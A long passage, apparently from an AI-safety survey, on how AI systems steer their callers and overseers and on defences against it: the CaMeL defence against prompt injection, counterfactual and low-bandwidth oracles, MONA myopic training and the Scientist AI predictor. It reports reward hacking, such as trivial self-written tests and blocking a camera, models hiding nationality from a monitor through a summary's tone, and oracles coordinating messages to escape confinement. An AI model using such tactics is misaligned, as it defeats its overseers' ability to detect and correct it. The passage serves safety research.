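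These cases show that contaminated reports can redirect an orchestrator, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They also differ from steering by the planner, because the outsider chose the text for its effect and the sub-agent passed it on without being rewarded for it. Changing the sub-agent's reward would therefore not remove the attack, although training it to recognize planted text might make the attack less successful.

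### Influence learned in training

A sub-agent that has learned to steer its orchestrator could write the same report as one that made an honest mistake, so a single transcript isn't enough to distinguish the two. The AOrchestra and Hermes experiments can't distinguish them either, because neither rewarded sub-agents for the effects of their reports.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues in the previous section are closer to this case. Their assistant learned to hide failed bookings because simulated users gave higher ratings when it did. An orchestrator that reads a sub-agent's summary and then affects its reward is in a similar position to those users. But the result may not carry over, because an orchestrator may check reports more carefully than a simulated user does, and a team reward may depend on facts that the sub-agent cannot hide in any summary.

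A developer could test this by training two copies of a sub-agent, one on a team reward and one on a local reward, and then having both summarize the same records of finished work. If the first copy left out more of the problems that hurt the team's score, the reward would be the likely cause. The developer could also train a third copy on the team reward, but with an orchestrator that ignored its reports. Any omissions that the first copy learned and the third did not would have to come from the orchestrator's reactions.

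### Fixing the steps before reading the data

Another approach is to limit what a report can change. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that does this with two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the untrusted data and returns the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. It has no access to tools, and the first model never receives the values.

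Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The program opens the meeting notes, has the second model extract Bob's address and the name of the document, and then sends the file. If someone has added "delete the user's files" to the notes, the program doesn't delete them, because it contains no step for deleting files.

The planted text could still change the address or the document's name. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before using a tool. For example, it could block the email or ask the user to approve it if the address came from a document that outsiders can edit.

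Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that handle untrusted data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defense.

Writing the program in advance could be more limiting for open-ended research. In the museum task, the orchestrator didn't know which catalogue numbers to check until the first sub-agent reported that its guess was wrong. A program written in advance would have needed a step for that possibility. However, giving an orchestrator more freedom to change its plans in response to findings also lets false findings change them more.

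Some influence also remains through the values themselves. If a program does one thing after a "yes" and another after a "no", whoever controls that value chooses between them, and three such choices can produce up to eight different runs. A free-text value allows much more influence. The program may show it to the user as a summary, and the user may base the next request on it.

CaMeL limits these effects but does not change why the second model returns the value it does. Suppose a program asks whether a customer has an unpaid invoice, and a "yes" starts a long reminder procedure that often fails. If developers trained the second model on whether the whole task succeeded, and counted a run without the procedure as a success, a false "no" would earn more reward on average than a correct "yes". The program would still follow its fixed steps correctly, but the customer would never receive a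 reminder.

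## Oracles rewarded only when unread, or limited to a short list of answers

A designer can also change a system's incentives for giving particular answers, or restrict which answers it can give. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes one design of each kind for oracles, which are systems that can affect the world only through their answers.

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore give that answer. Nobody knows how persuasive future systems will be, but a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

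### Grading the answers that nobody reads

A developer could switch the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads it. The oracle would then gain nothing by persuading people, but it would also gain nothing by being right. The *counterfactual oracle* solves this by earning its reward from a few answers that nobody reads:

1. A person asks for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter.
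2. The oracle answers with a number *o*, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then does the person read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader waits for the true value of *F*, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this an *erasure*.

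Let *I* be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and let *S* be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*).

Answers that people read contribute nothing, so the oracle only has to consider how *o* would score after an erasure. With squared error as the penalty and a probability *ε* of erasure, its expected reward is

−*ε* × [(*o* − *m*)² + *v*],

where *m* is the average value of *F* after an erasure and *v* is its variance, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Since nobody reads the answer in those cases, *o* can't affect *m* or *v*. The forecaster in the startup example could raise its score by making the event more predictable, but this oracle can only bring *o* closer to *m*. Its best answer is

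*o* = *m* = E[*F* | erasure],

the value it would expect if nobody saw its answer. The same holds for any proper scoring rule.

The oracle must not be able to predict whether its answer will be erased. Any answer that someone reads earns 0, so if the oracle knew its answer would be read, it would have no reason to give an accurate one. The erasures also have to be random. If they happened only during power cuts, for example, the oracle would predict profits for quarters with power cuts.

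A person can ask several questions at once, and the oracle's reward is then the sum of the scores. Some questions can ask for something other than an average. For example, with a suitable scoring rule, the oracle can name the most likely value of *F* and state its probability.

### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if people read a prediction of 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

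The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company the question was about, and it learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones, because it was still predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

The size of this remaining error depends on the profit rule. When people read a prediction that would have been exactly right if nobody read it, the actual profit is 30% higher than predicted, so the oracle's prediction is too low by 1.8 for the company that would have made 6 and by 7.5 for the one that would have made 25. If people ask about every company equally often, the average squared error is about 19. For the company that would have made 6, only a prediction of 10.5 would still be right after people read it.

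The experiment confirms that training on unread answers teaches a network to predict the unread outcome. It can't show whether a more capable oracle would avoid influencing its readers, since this network had no information about readers and no way to plan around them. The method also takes many questions, about 100,000 to get 1,000 graded examples if one answer in 100 is erased.

### Incentive and ability in a causal diagram

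*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a diagram of four nodes: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. In an ordinary oracle, an arrow runs from the question to the answer, and another runs from the answer to the world because people read the answer and act on it. All three also have arrows to the reward, because together they determine whether the answer was correct.

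The path from answer to world to reward gives an ordinary oracle both a reason and a way to influence the world. The counterfactual oracle breaks this path in one of two places, depending on a coin flip:

| | Arrows removed | Reason to influence the world? | Way to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary oracle** | None | Yes | Yes |
| **Someone reads the answer** | All arrows into the reward | No | Yes |
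| **Erasure** | The arrow from answer to world | Yes | No |

When someone reads the answer, the third condition for steering fails, because nothing the reader does can change the score. If the answer is erased, the caller never receives it, so the first condition fails.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the same design with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual world.

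Each diagram covers a single question. If the oracle also valued its rewards on later questions, its answer would have a new path to reward. It could give one reader a forecast that bankrupts a company, then predict that company's profit very accurately in a later quarter when its answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore require each task to be *episodic*, so that the oracle counts only the reward for the current question.

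An episodic reward may not be enough if developers also select among oracles. If they run many copies for a year and keep the ones with the best average scores, a copy whose answers, when read, happened to make companies more predictable would do well, much as cooperative learners survived selection in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Moving the copies between groups of users might help, but it would have the same problems as context swapping.

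The design also doesn't prevent a harmful answer from appearing by accident. An untrained oracle that writes free text could in principle produce a persuasive message at random. This is extremely unlikely, and the reward wouldn't make it more common.

### Erasure inside the planner's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that never has to hide a real answer. The oracle can only display text on a screen. It uses one model of the world it learns from, where people read the screen, and another of a *planning world*, where people see a blank screen whatever the oracle writes. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays it on the real screen.

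This resembles Arbital's planning oracle, which scores plans as though people will carry them out, whereas Holtman's oracle scores answers as though nobody will ever see them.

Holtman's version always gives the caller an answer, but the oracle has to predict what people would do after seeing a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's version, erasures provide these cases, and Holtman compares them to a learning system's exploratory actions. He suggests that an oracle without erasures could learn from occasions when people asked about something else. For example, a person who has just read a rainfall forecast knows no more about next quarter's profits than someone looking at a blank screen.

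The two versions also protect the caller differently. Actually erasing the answer breaks the link between it and the graded outcome, whatever the oracle believes. Holtman's planning world leaves that link in place in the real world but makes the search ignore it. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, erasure removes the incentive, while the planning world hides it. Developers could therefore expose the oracle to the hidden incentive again by training it on how its displayed answers turned out.

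### Questions that can be graded unread

The counterfactual oracle works only for questions with a clear result, because the grader must be able to find that result by itself after an answer is erased. This is easy for a stock price three months from now. But if a doctor asks whether a new treatment will work, the answer is informative only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Otherwise, the grader has no result to compare the answer with.

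Some results also take too long to arrive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking for the best way to have a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century for each reward would make training too slow, and following bad advice for that long would be very harmful. For such questions they point to *debate*, in which two systems argue for different answers and a person rewards the more convincing one. But the reward then depends on persuading a reader, which erasure was meant to prevent.

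Plans raise a further problem, because most can't be tested unless someone follows them. If the login planner's report were hidden, nobody would build the login system and there would be no break-ins to count. A machine could carry out the plan automatically, but then the report would affect the world even though nobody had read it. A grader could check some features of a plan without following it, such as whether it covers every requirement, but the oracle's reward would then depend on those features and not on whether the plan worked. The counterfactual design therefore suits forecasters much better than planners.

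The grader also has to be secure. Nobody looks at the answer after an erasure, so nobody would notice if it exploited a fault in the grading program. An oracle has little to exploit in a grader that subtracts one number from another, but much more in one that runs code or interprets a long text.

### Why nobody may ask a second oracle

After an erasure, the person who asked the question still has no answer and may want to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke rule this out because, if the first oracle expects it to happen, its best answer describes a world where people have read the second oracle's forecast.

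In the example of the company that would have made 6, the owners ask a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased. The second oracle predicts 6, the owners read this, and the profit becomes 7.8. The first oracle learns from such cases to predict 7.8. When people later read that prediction, the profit becomes 4.2 + 4.68 = 8.88. The first oracle's prediction accounts for the influence of the second oracle's forecast but not for its own influence.

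Holtman notes that his version has the same weakness. If the people in the planning world routinely turn to a second oracle when their screen is blank, the answer on the real screen becomes harder to interpret.

The problem can also arise when nobody deliberately asks twice. Suppose two banks each run a counterfactual oracle and normally publish its forecasts. The erasures are independent, so when one oracle's forecast is hidden, the other's is nearly always public. If investors respond to one public forecast as they do in the experiment, each oracle learns to predict 4.2 plus 60% of whatever the other predicts:

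| | First oracle | Second oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After one round of learning | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| After two rounds | 8.88 | 8.88 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The two oracles settle on 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that erasure was supposed to avoid, except on the rare occasions when both forecasts are hidden. They reach this figure by learning from each other's effects, even though neither gains anything by steering investors. In Heitzig's startup example, where several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, two such oracles could end up at 10% or 90% depending on where they started.

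The banks could prevent this by using the same coin flip, so that both forecasts disappear together. But competing companies may not know that they are asking the same question, and a widely used oracle could have many imitators.

### The world the reader is in

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle describes a situation its reader is not in. Heitzig makes this objection to the simplest version, which asks how likely an event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect. Anyone who reads the answer knows this premise is false, and knew it would be when they asked. The answer is therefore about "the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe.

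An oracle rewarded only when unread would serve the startup founder badly. Her chance of success is 40% if nobody gets an answer, so the oracle reports 40%. She and her investors read this and become more cautious, which lowers her chance to 31%. The forecast was right for the case where nobody read it, but she has to decide whether to leave her job after she and her investors have read it.

Armstrong and O'Rorke say the oracle predicts a world where nobody saw its answer, and their experiment measures how far off the prediction is when people do see it. Whether this error matters depends on why the person is asking.

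Holtman gives one reason to prefer the unread forecast. When people ask an oracle about future risks, they want its predictions to prove false because someone acts on them. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing this year, and its owners will make a repair that cuts the chance to 1% if they read a forecast of 5% or more. No forecast can be correct after they read it, because any forecast of 5% or more leads to a 1% chance of failure and any lower forecast leaves the chance at 30%. The counterfactual oracle reports 30%, which is false once the owners have read it but tells them the risk they needed to know about.

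This reply helps a reader who wants to know what will happen if they carry on as before, but not the founder, who wants to know what will happen now. She could correct the forecast by estimating how her investors will react, but if she published her correction, they would react to that too. The oracle is more useful to her if only she reads it, because one person's knowledge usually changes the outcome less than a public announcement does.

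Another reply is to ask how likely an event would be "if you were to output *q*", for several values of *q*. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposed this before Heitzig's paper was published. Each answer describes a world where people have received a particular forecast. The founder could learn that her chance would be 31% after a forecast of 40%, and 90% after a forecast of 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers is still an open problem, since most of these forecasts will never be given. Someone also has to decide which forecast to release.

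Others reject the idea of predicting what would happen if no one read the answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a predictor that takes the effects of its own released answers into account. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

How an oracle treats its own influence also depends on how developers train it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle trained on historical data could learn any of several policies that fit the data equally well. One might predict what will really happen, and another what would happen in some counterfactual world. If the records date from before anyone used the oracle, both policies give the same answers in training and differ only later. Random erasures separate the two better. An oracle that expected readers, and so predicted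 7.8 for the company that would make 6, would lose points each time its answer was hidden.

An oracle rewarded only when unread can still do harm, even if it has no incentive to influence people. The radiotherapy model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example was close to a counterfactual oracle because its training records predated its use. Its forecasts were accurate under the old treatment policy, but doctors needed to know who would benefit from treatment, and the model didn't predict that.

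### Choosing from a short list

The *low-bandwidth oracle*, Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, avoids the wrong-world problem because people always read its answer and then score it against what happens. It can choose only from a list of allowed answers. The designer leaves out any that might lead to the oracle's release, so even an oracle that wants to escape has no answer that would free it. The most extreme version can answer only yes or no. A designer could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

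Suppose the list contains five companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people act on the answer, and a week later its reward is

(5 − rank) / 4,

so the best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle has no room for arguments, threats or promises, but it can still influence the result:

| | Rise if the oracle doesn't name it | Rise if it does |
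|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5% | 6% |
| Company B | 2% | 9% |

If the other three companies do worse, naming either A or B makes that company the best performer and earns the full reward. The reward gives the oracle no reason to choose one over the other, even though A would have done better if nobody had asked. If the reward were the size of the rise, the oracle would name B.

All three conditions for steering can therefore still hold, and the list only limits how much steering is possible. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions where reading the answer doesn't affect the outcome, or at least doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where an unlikely result becomes likely just because the oracle names it.

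A short answer can still be unsafe. "Yes" is harmless in reply to a question about tomorrow's rain, but not in reply to "Should we connect you to the internet?" For each question, the designer has to check what people will do with each allowed answer.

In return, the caller can ask about things that are hard to measure. A funder who wants to know which research project is most promising can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment can be entirely subjective. The funder has to pay for a second project, and the comparison could be unfair if people work harder on the project that the oracle recommended.

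### Safe answers that are dangerous together

The low-bandwidth oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current question. A five-bit answer can take 32 values, enough to encode one letter of the alphabet. A single letter is unlikely to persuade anyone, but an oracle that maximized its total reward over 100 questions could use its answers to spell out a 100-character message. That message might lead to the oracle's release even though every answer was on the list.

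Splitting the work among several oracles can create the same danger. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that specifying one takes ten bits, and the designer trusts no message longer than five bits. One oracle could supply the first five bits of the answer and another the last five.

Having two oracles each write half of a message is safe if the designer can check the first half by itself. The designer can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so neither has anything to gain from what the other writes. But if the designer can't judge the first half without the second, neither oracle can be rewarded until both halves are written, and both rewards depend on the combined message. Each oracle could write half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if it led to their release. Two copies of the same program might not need to communicate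 to do this, because each could work out what the other would write.

Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that the best questions for this design break down into small parts, each of which the caller can verify before asking about the next. Many plans don't divide this way. For example, an oracle's choice of database for a login system may look sensible and earn its reward before the developer reaches the encryption step and finds that the database doesn't work with the encryption.

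## Training each step on its own, with an overseer who looks ahead

The oracle in the login example could earn its reward for naming a database before anyone found that the encryption didn't work with it. As soon as the oracle names a database, a developer could instead have an overseer estimate how well it will serve the later steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea and tested it in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Each step earns credit for its immediate result and for the overseer's estimate of its future value, but the results of later steps don't change that credit.

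MONA is meant to prevent the multi-step reward hacks described earlier. Developers usually fix reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the problem, but MONA should also work when nobody notices it.

### The two training rules

Write *s*ᵢ for the situation at step *i*, *a* for the action and *r* for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ)],

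where the sum runs over all later steps *j*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval, *r*ᴬ, and favors the action with the highest

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward.

In the first section's two-call example, report A was worth 10 now and 2 later, and report B was worth 9 now and 8 later, so ordinary training with γ = 1 favors B. Under MONA, the choice depends on what the overseer expects before the second call takes place:

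| Overseer's view of the second call | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no difference, and gives each report 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Expects B to help, and gives A 2 and B 8 | 12 | 17 |
| Expects trouble from B, and gives A 5 and B 0 | 15 | 9 |

MONA favors B only if the overseer rates B's future more than one point above A's. Suppose B earns its later points by leaving a gap in the plan, so that the caller comes back with an easy question. Even if the overseer misses the gap, MONA still favors A as long as the overseer sees no particular merit in B.

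*MONA* also uses a causal influence diagram to prove that, at each step, the agent has an incentive to control the present situation, reward and approval, but not any later situation or reward. A planner trained this way gains nothing by steering the caller's next question, though it can still gain by impressing the overseer.

### Easy tests for one's own program

In the paper's first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests from a description of the problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

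After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing tests that almost any program could pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to programs that always returned the same value. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on tests that the model hadn't written.

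The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the grade for the program. Suppose easy tests lower the test grade from 0.9 to 0.7 but raise the share of tests passed from 60% to 100%. Ordinary training then gives the easy tests 0.07 + 1 = 1.07 points and the better tests 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69. MONA counts only the test grade when scoring the tests, so it gives the easy ones 0.07 points and the better ones 0.09.

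In a podcast interview with David Lindner, who ran this experiment, Filan (2025) questioned why MONA had worked. Easy tests can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks. MONA would then not discourage them, and the outcome would depend on which tests the model tended to write anyway. Lindner thought the grading model probably scored thorough tests higher without being told to, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. His team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone.

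Both methods used the same grader, so the comparison is good evidence that the exploit came from passing the program's reward back to the tests. It is weaker evidence that MONA would work when the overseer can't tell a step that sets up an exploit from an honest one. Lindner expects that in most cases a step that sets up an exploit will look at least slightly worse to a person.

### Nationality hidden in a summary

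The second experiment resembles a planner and its caller, although one model filled both roles. The model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then read only the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality.

In the artificial data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by whether income exceeded expenses was right only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

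Over five runs, the model with ordinary training exceeded this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It conveyed each applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had little money to spare. Swapping nationalities made the model's decisions much worse, which shows that it relied on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

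In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's effect and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still used tone. The researchers suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but it is less clear that the monitor caused the model to hide it.

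### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple agent on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, minus a small penalty for every step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

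Agents that optimized one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew longer. The approval was based on a calculation of how much each move would help an agent that behaved as intended. With random errors added to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Even when the errors were large, agents trained with some horizons performed well without learning to block the camera.

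The researchers also started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped this behavior. This suggests that the method can remove an exploit an agent has already learned, as well as making new ones harder to find. But the approval in this experiment came from a known solution to the task, which a real overseer often won't have.

Agents given ordinary training learned the exploit in all three settings. *MONA* reports the exploit rate at each horizon for the grid task, but for the two language-model tasks it gives learning curves and no exploit rates. A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could have taken turns winning at very low prices. With ordinary training they tried this, sometimes signaling their price limits through their opening bids, but they ended up competing, as they did under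 MONA. The researchers think their training setup was probably at fault.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA can't teach an agent to prefer a step whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who graded each move in advance would probably have given it a low grade.

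The loss depends on how good the overseer's estimates are. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible play would earn, MONA finds the best strategy. If approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better by choosing a better action at each step, which makes it more promising than training an agent to copy the expert. But a planner's overseer may not be able to estimate these values at all. For example, a research manager may have no idea which of three experiments will lead to a discovery until someone has run them.

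In early 2025, the researchers advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it when developers can't trust their measures of success or can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures.

### Approval based on what the reader does

In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the overseer's estimates by using observed outcomes. They gave each summary to a separate decision-maker, a model that their training left unchanged, and based the overseer's approval on its decision. The summary-writing model still optimized only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through the summaries' tone, and the decision-maker's answers followed that tone.

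In this experiment, the closest in the paper to a planner with a separate caller, the planner learned to steer the caller through a single report. All three conditions from the first section hold, because the decision depended on the summary and the approval depended on the decision. As with the break-ins score, crediting only one call didn't prevent the steering.

Another test compared how well the model and an unchanged decision-maker did when they read the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the decision-maker did almost as well as the model, so the tone was affecting a reader that had never trained with the writer. Later, the model gained more from its own summaries than the decision-maker did, apparently because it had learned to read signals that an outsider would miss. Replacing a caller that had trained alongside its planner might therefore remove the effect of those signals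 but not the effect of tone.

*MONA* ranks ways to produce approval by how far they let outcomes back in. Applied to the login planner, from safest to least safe, the main options are:

| How the overseer judges the plan | How an exploit could earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the job from here | Only if it fits how the overseer would do the job |
| Predicts how well the planner will do from here | Only if the overseer expects it to be useful |
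| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may foresee the high score and not mention how it comes about |
| Carries out the rest of the plan in a simulator | The plan may nudge the overseer into completing the exploit |
| Waits for the real outcome | In any way that ordinary training would reward |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in the main versions of their language-model experiments.

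Outcomes can also influence training more slowly, through the overseer. Suppose a company retrains an automated overseer every month on which past plans led to satisfied customers. A plan's outcome doesn't affect its own score. But if some of last month's plans did well because they steered customers toward easy questions, the overseer may learn to approve of similar plans, and this month's planner will then score higher by writing them.

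### Exploits that fit in one report

MONA isn't designed to stop a model from earning a high mark with a single bad action. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often with ordinary training than with MONA. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long programs.

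The shorter printer list is also an exploit of this kind. An overseer who doesn't know about the cheaper printer may give the list a high mark, and MONA will then reinforce the omission. Having the overseer search for printers independently would help, but it would also help with ordinary training, because it improves the overseer's knowledge.

Lindner argues that exploits are easier to catch within one step, because the system has fewer ways to fool people and less chance to lead them into situations they don't understand. This depends on how much a step contains. A planner can return a 50-page plan in one call, with dozens of decisions that support one another. The paper advises developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so this planner might have to submit its plan one section at a time. The planner could also explain each section, which would help the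 overseer understand it but also give the planner more opportunity to persuade them.

### Approval-directed agents and objections to myopic training

MONA builds on the *approval-directed agents* that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly after reflection. Christiano's rule describes how the agent makes decisions, whereas MONA only determines how training assigns credit. A model trained with MONA could score well without ever considering what the overseer would approve of.

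Some researchers doubt that training one step at a time makes a system any safer. They point out that a developer can convert any approval function *M* into an ordinary reward that favors the same choices:

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *s*′ is the next situation, and the subtracted term is the highest approval available there. Suppose the overseer's approval is 15 for report A and 14 for report B, and the highest approval available on the second call is 2 after A and 8 after B. With γ = 1, an ordinary planner's expected total is 15 − 2 + 2 = 15 for A and 14 − 8 + 8 = 14 for B. The subtraction cancels whatever the planner would gain on the second call, so the planner chooses A, as MONA does.

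On this argument, any safety comes from the overseer's judgments rather than the short horizon. If the overseer wanted as many points as possible in the grid task and foresaw that blocking the camera would earn more, they would approve of blocking it, and MONA would train the agent to do so.

Defenders of myopic training reply that developers don't normally write rewards with that subtraction in them, and that mistakes in the two kinds of reward have different effects. If a faulty grader gives certain second reports five extra points, ordinary training reinforces both those reports and the first reports that lead to them. MONA also reinforces those second reports when they occur, but it gives the planner no reason to write first reports that lead to them. The conversion also assumes that the planner can't interfere with the grading.

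Filan raised a different objection, which came from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer grades the first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favor of AI. The overseer might approve of the first paragraph because they find the propaganda convincing, or just because they expect the book to sell well. Training would then reinforce a manipulative plan that spans the whole book, without ever using a reward from a later paragraph.

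The propaganda can convince the overseer in advance only if the overseer imagines it in some detail. An overseer who foresees only the outline is harder to fool, but can't properly credit a good plan that depends on details, such as choosing a database because it has one feature the encryption will need. MONA would protect such an overseer without much loss only if useful plans were easier to foresee than manipulative ones. The paper's language-model tasks had only two steps, too few to test this.

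MONA also doesn't determine what goals a model learns. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the episodes are short. This concern applies to MONA because its overseer rewards actions for their long-term value. A planner that came to care about an app's success over several years might accept a lower mark on one call to influence the next. Training would penalize this each time, but only until the developer stopped training the planner.

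## A predictor trained without regard to the effects of its answers

MONA still rewards a planner for the effects that an overseer expects a report to have. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a predictor whose training gives no credit for the effects of its answers. The wider system is called *Scientist AI*, because a good scientific theory explains the world rather than changing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people teaches them to choose outputs for their effects, and that this leads to flattery and unintended goals.

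The paper gives requirements and proofs for the predictor but no experiments, and it leaves open how to program some of the parts.

### Records of facts and records of claims

Developers first turn their raw sources into a fixed dataset with two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

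An ordinary language model learns to write what the company would write, but this predictor has to explain why the company wrote it. The possible explanations for any claim must include that it is true, so training gives the predictor practice at judging claims that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues expect it to rely on facts because one fact can explain what many different people say, but they present this as an assumption that developers should test.

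The predictor is trained to approximate the *posterior*, the probabilities obtained by updating a *prior* (the probabilities before seeing any data) on the dataset. Let *Q* be the predictor and *P*ₙ the posterior after *n* records. The *loss*, *J*(*Q*), measures how far *Q* is from *P*ₙ and is zero only when they are equal. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates *P*ₙ, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can compute *P*ₙ exactly for questions this broad, so any real predictor will differ from it.

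The predictor is also *stateless*, meaning its answer depends only on the current query. This makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over several calls, but a caller can still paste earlier answers into a new query. Answers can also fit together without any memory, just as separate oracles could each write half of a message.

An outer program, the *scaffold*, releases or withholds the predictor's answers. Its designers specify a harm *H*, and before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of *H* with and without the release. It compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.70, and a rise from 50% to 51% is an increase of 0.04. If the increase reaches a limit *α*, the scaffold releases nothing. With a limit of 0.5, it would block an answer that caused the first rise and release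 one that caused the second.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

In *consequence-invariant training*, developers must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the effects that releasing its answers has, is likely to have or ought to have. This rule applies to the loss, the updates to the predictor and the choice among its saved versions.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
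| Choosing the version that best explains the fixed dataset | Choosing the version with the smallest error after release |
| Training the predictor to forecast what an answer would cause | Rewarding the predictor when an answer causes something people like |
| Adding observed results to a larger dataset for a later training run | Feeding those results back into the current run |

In the startup example, choosing versions by their error after release would favor one that gave the founder a report of certain success or certain failure, since those two false reports had the smallest expected errors. Krueger and colleagues' tests showed that this kind of selection, which may look like ordinary quality control, can favor influence even when each learner trains on one step at a time.

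Within one training run, a fixed dataset keeps the effects of a predictor's answers from influencing its training, because the answers can't change the data. A later run can include the results of earlier answers as evidence about how people react, but developers must not use those results to choose the next predictor. A company that tried several designs for a year and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts would break this rule, even if it trained each design correctly.

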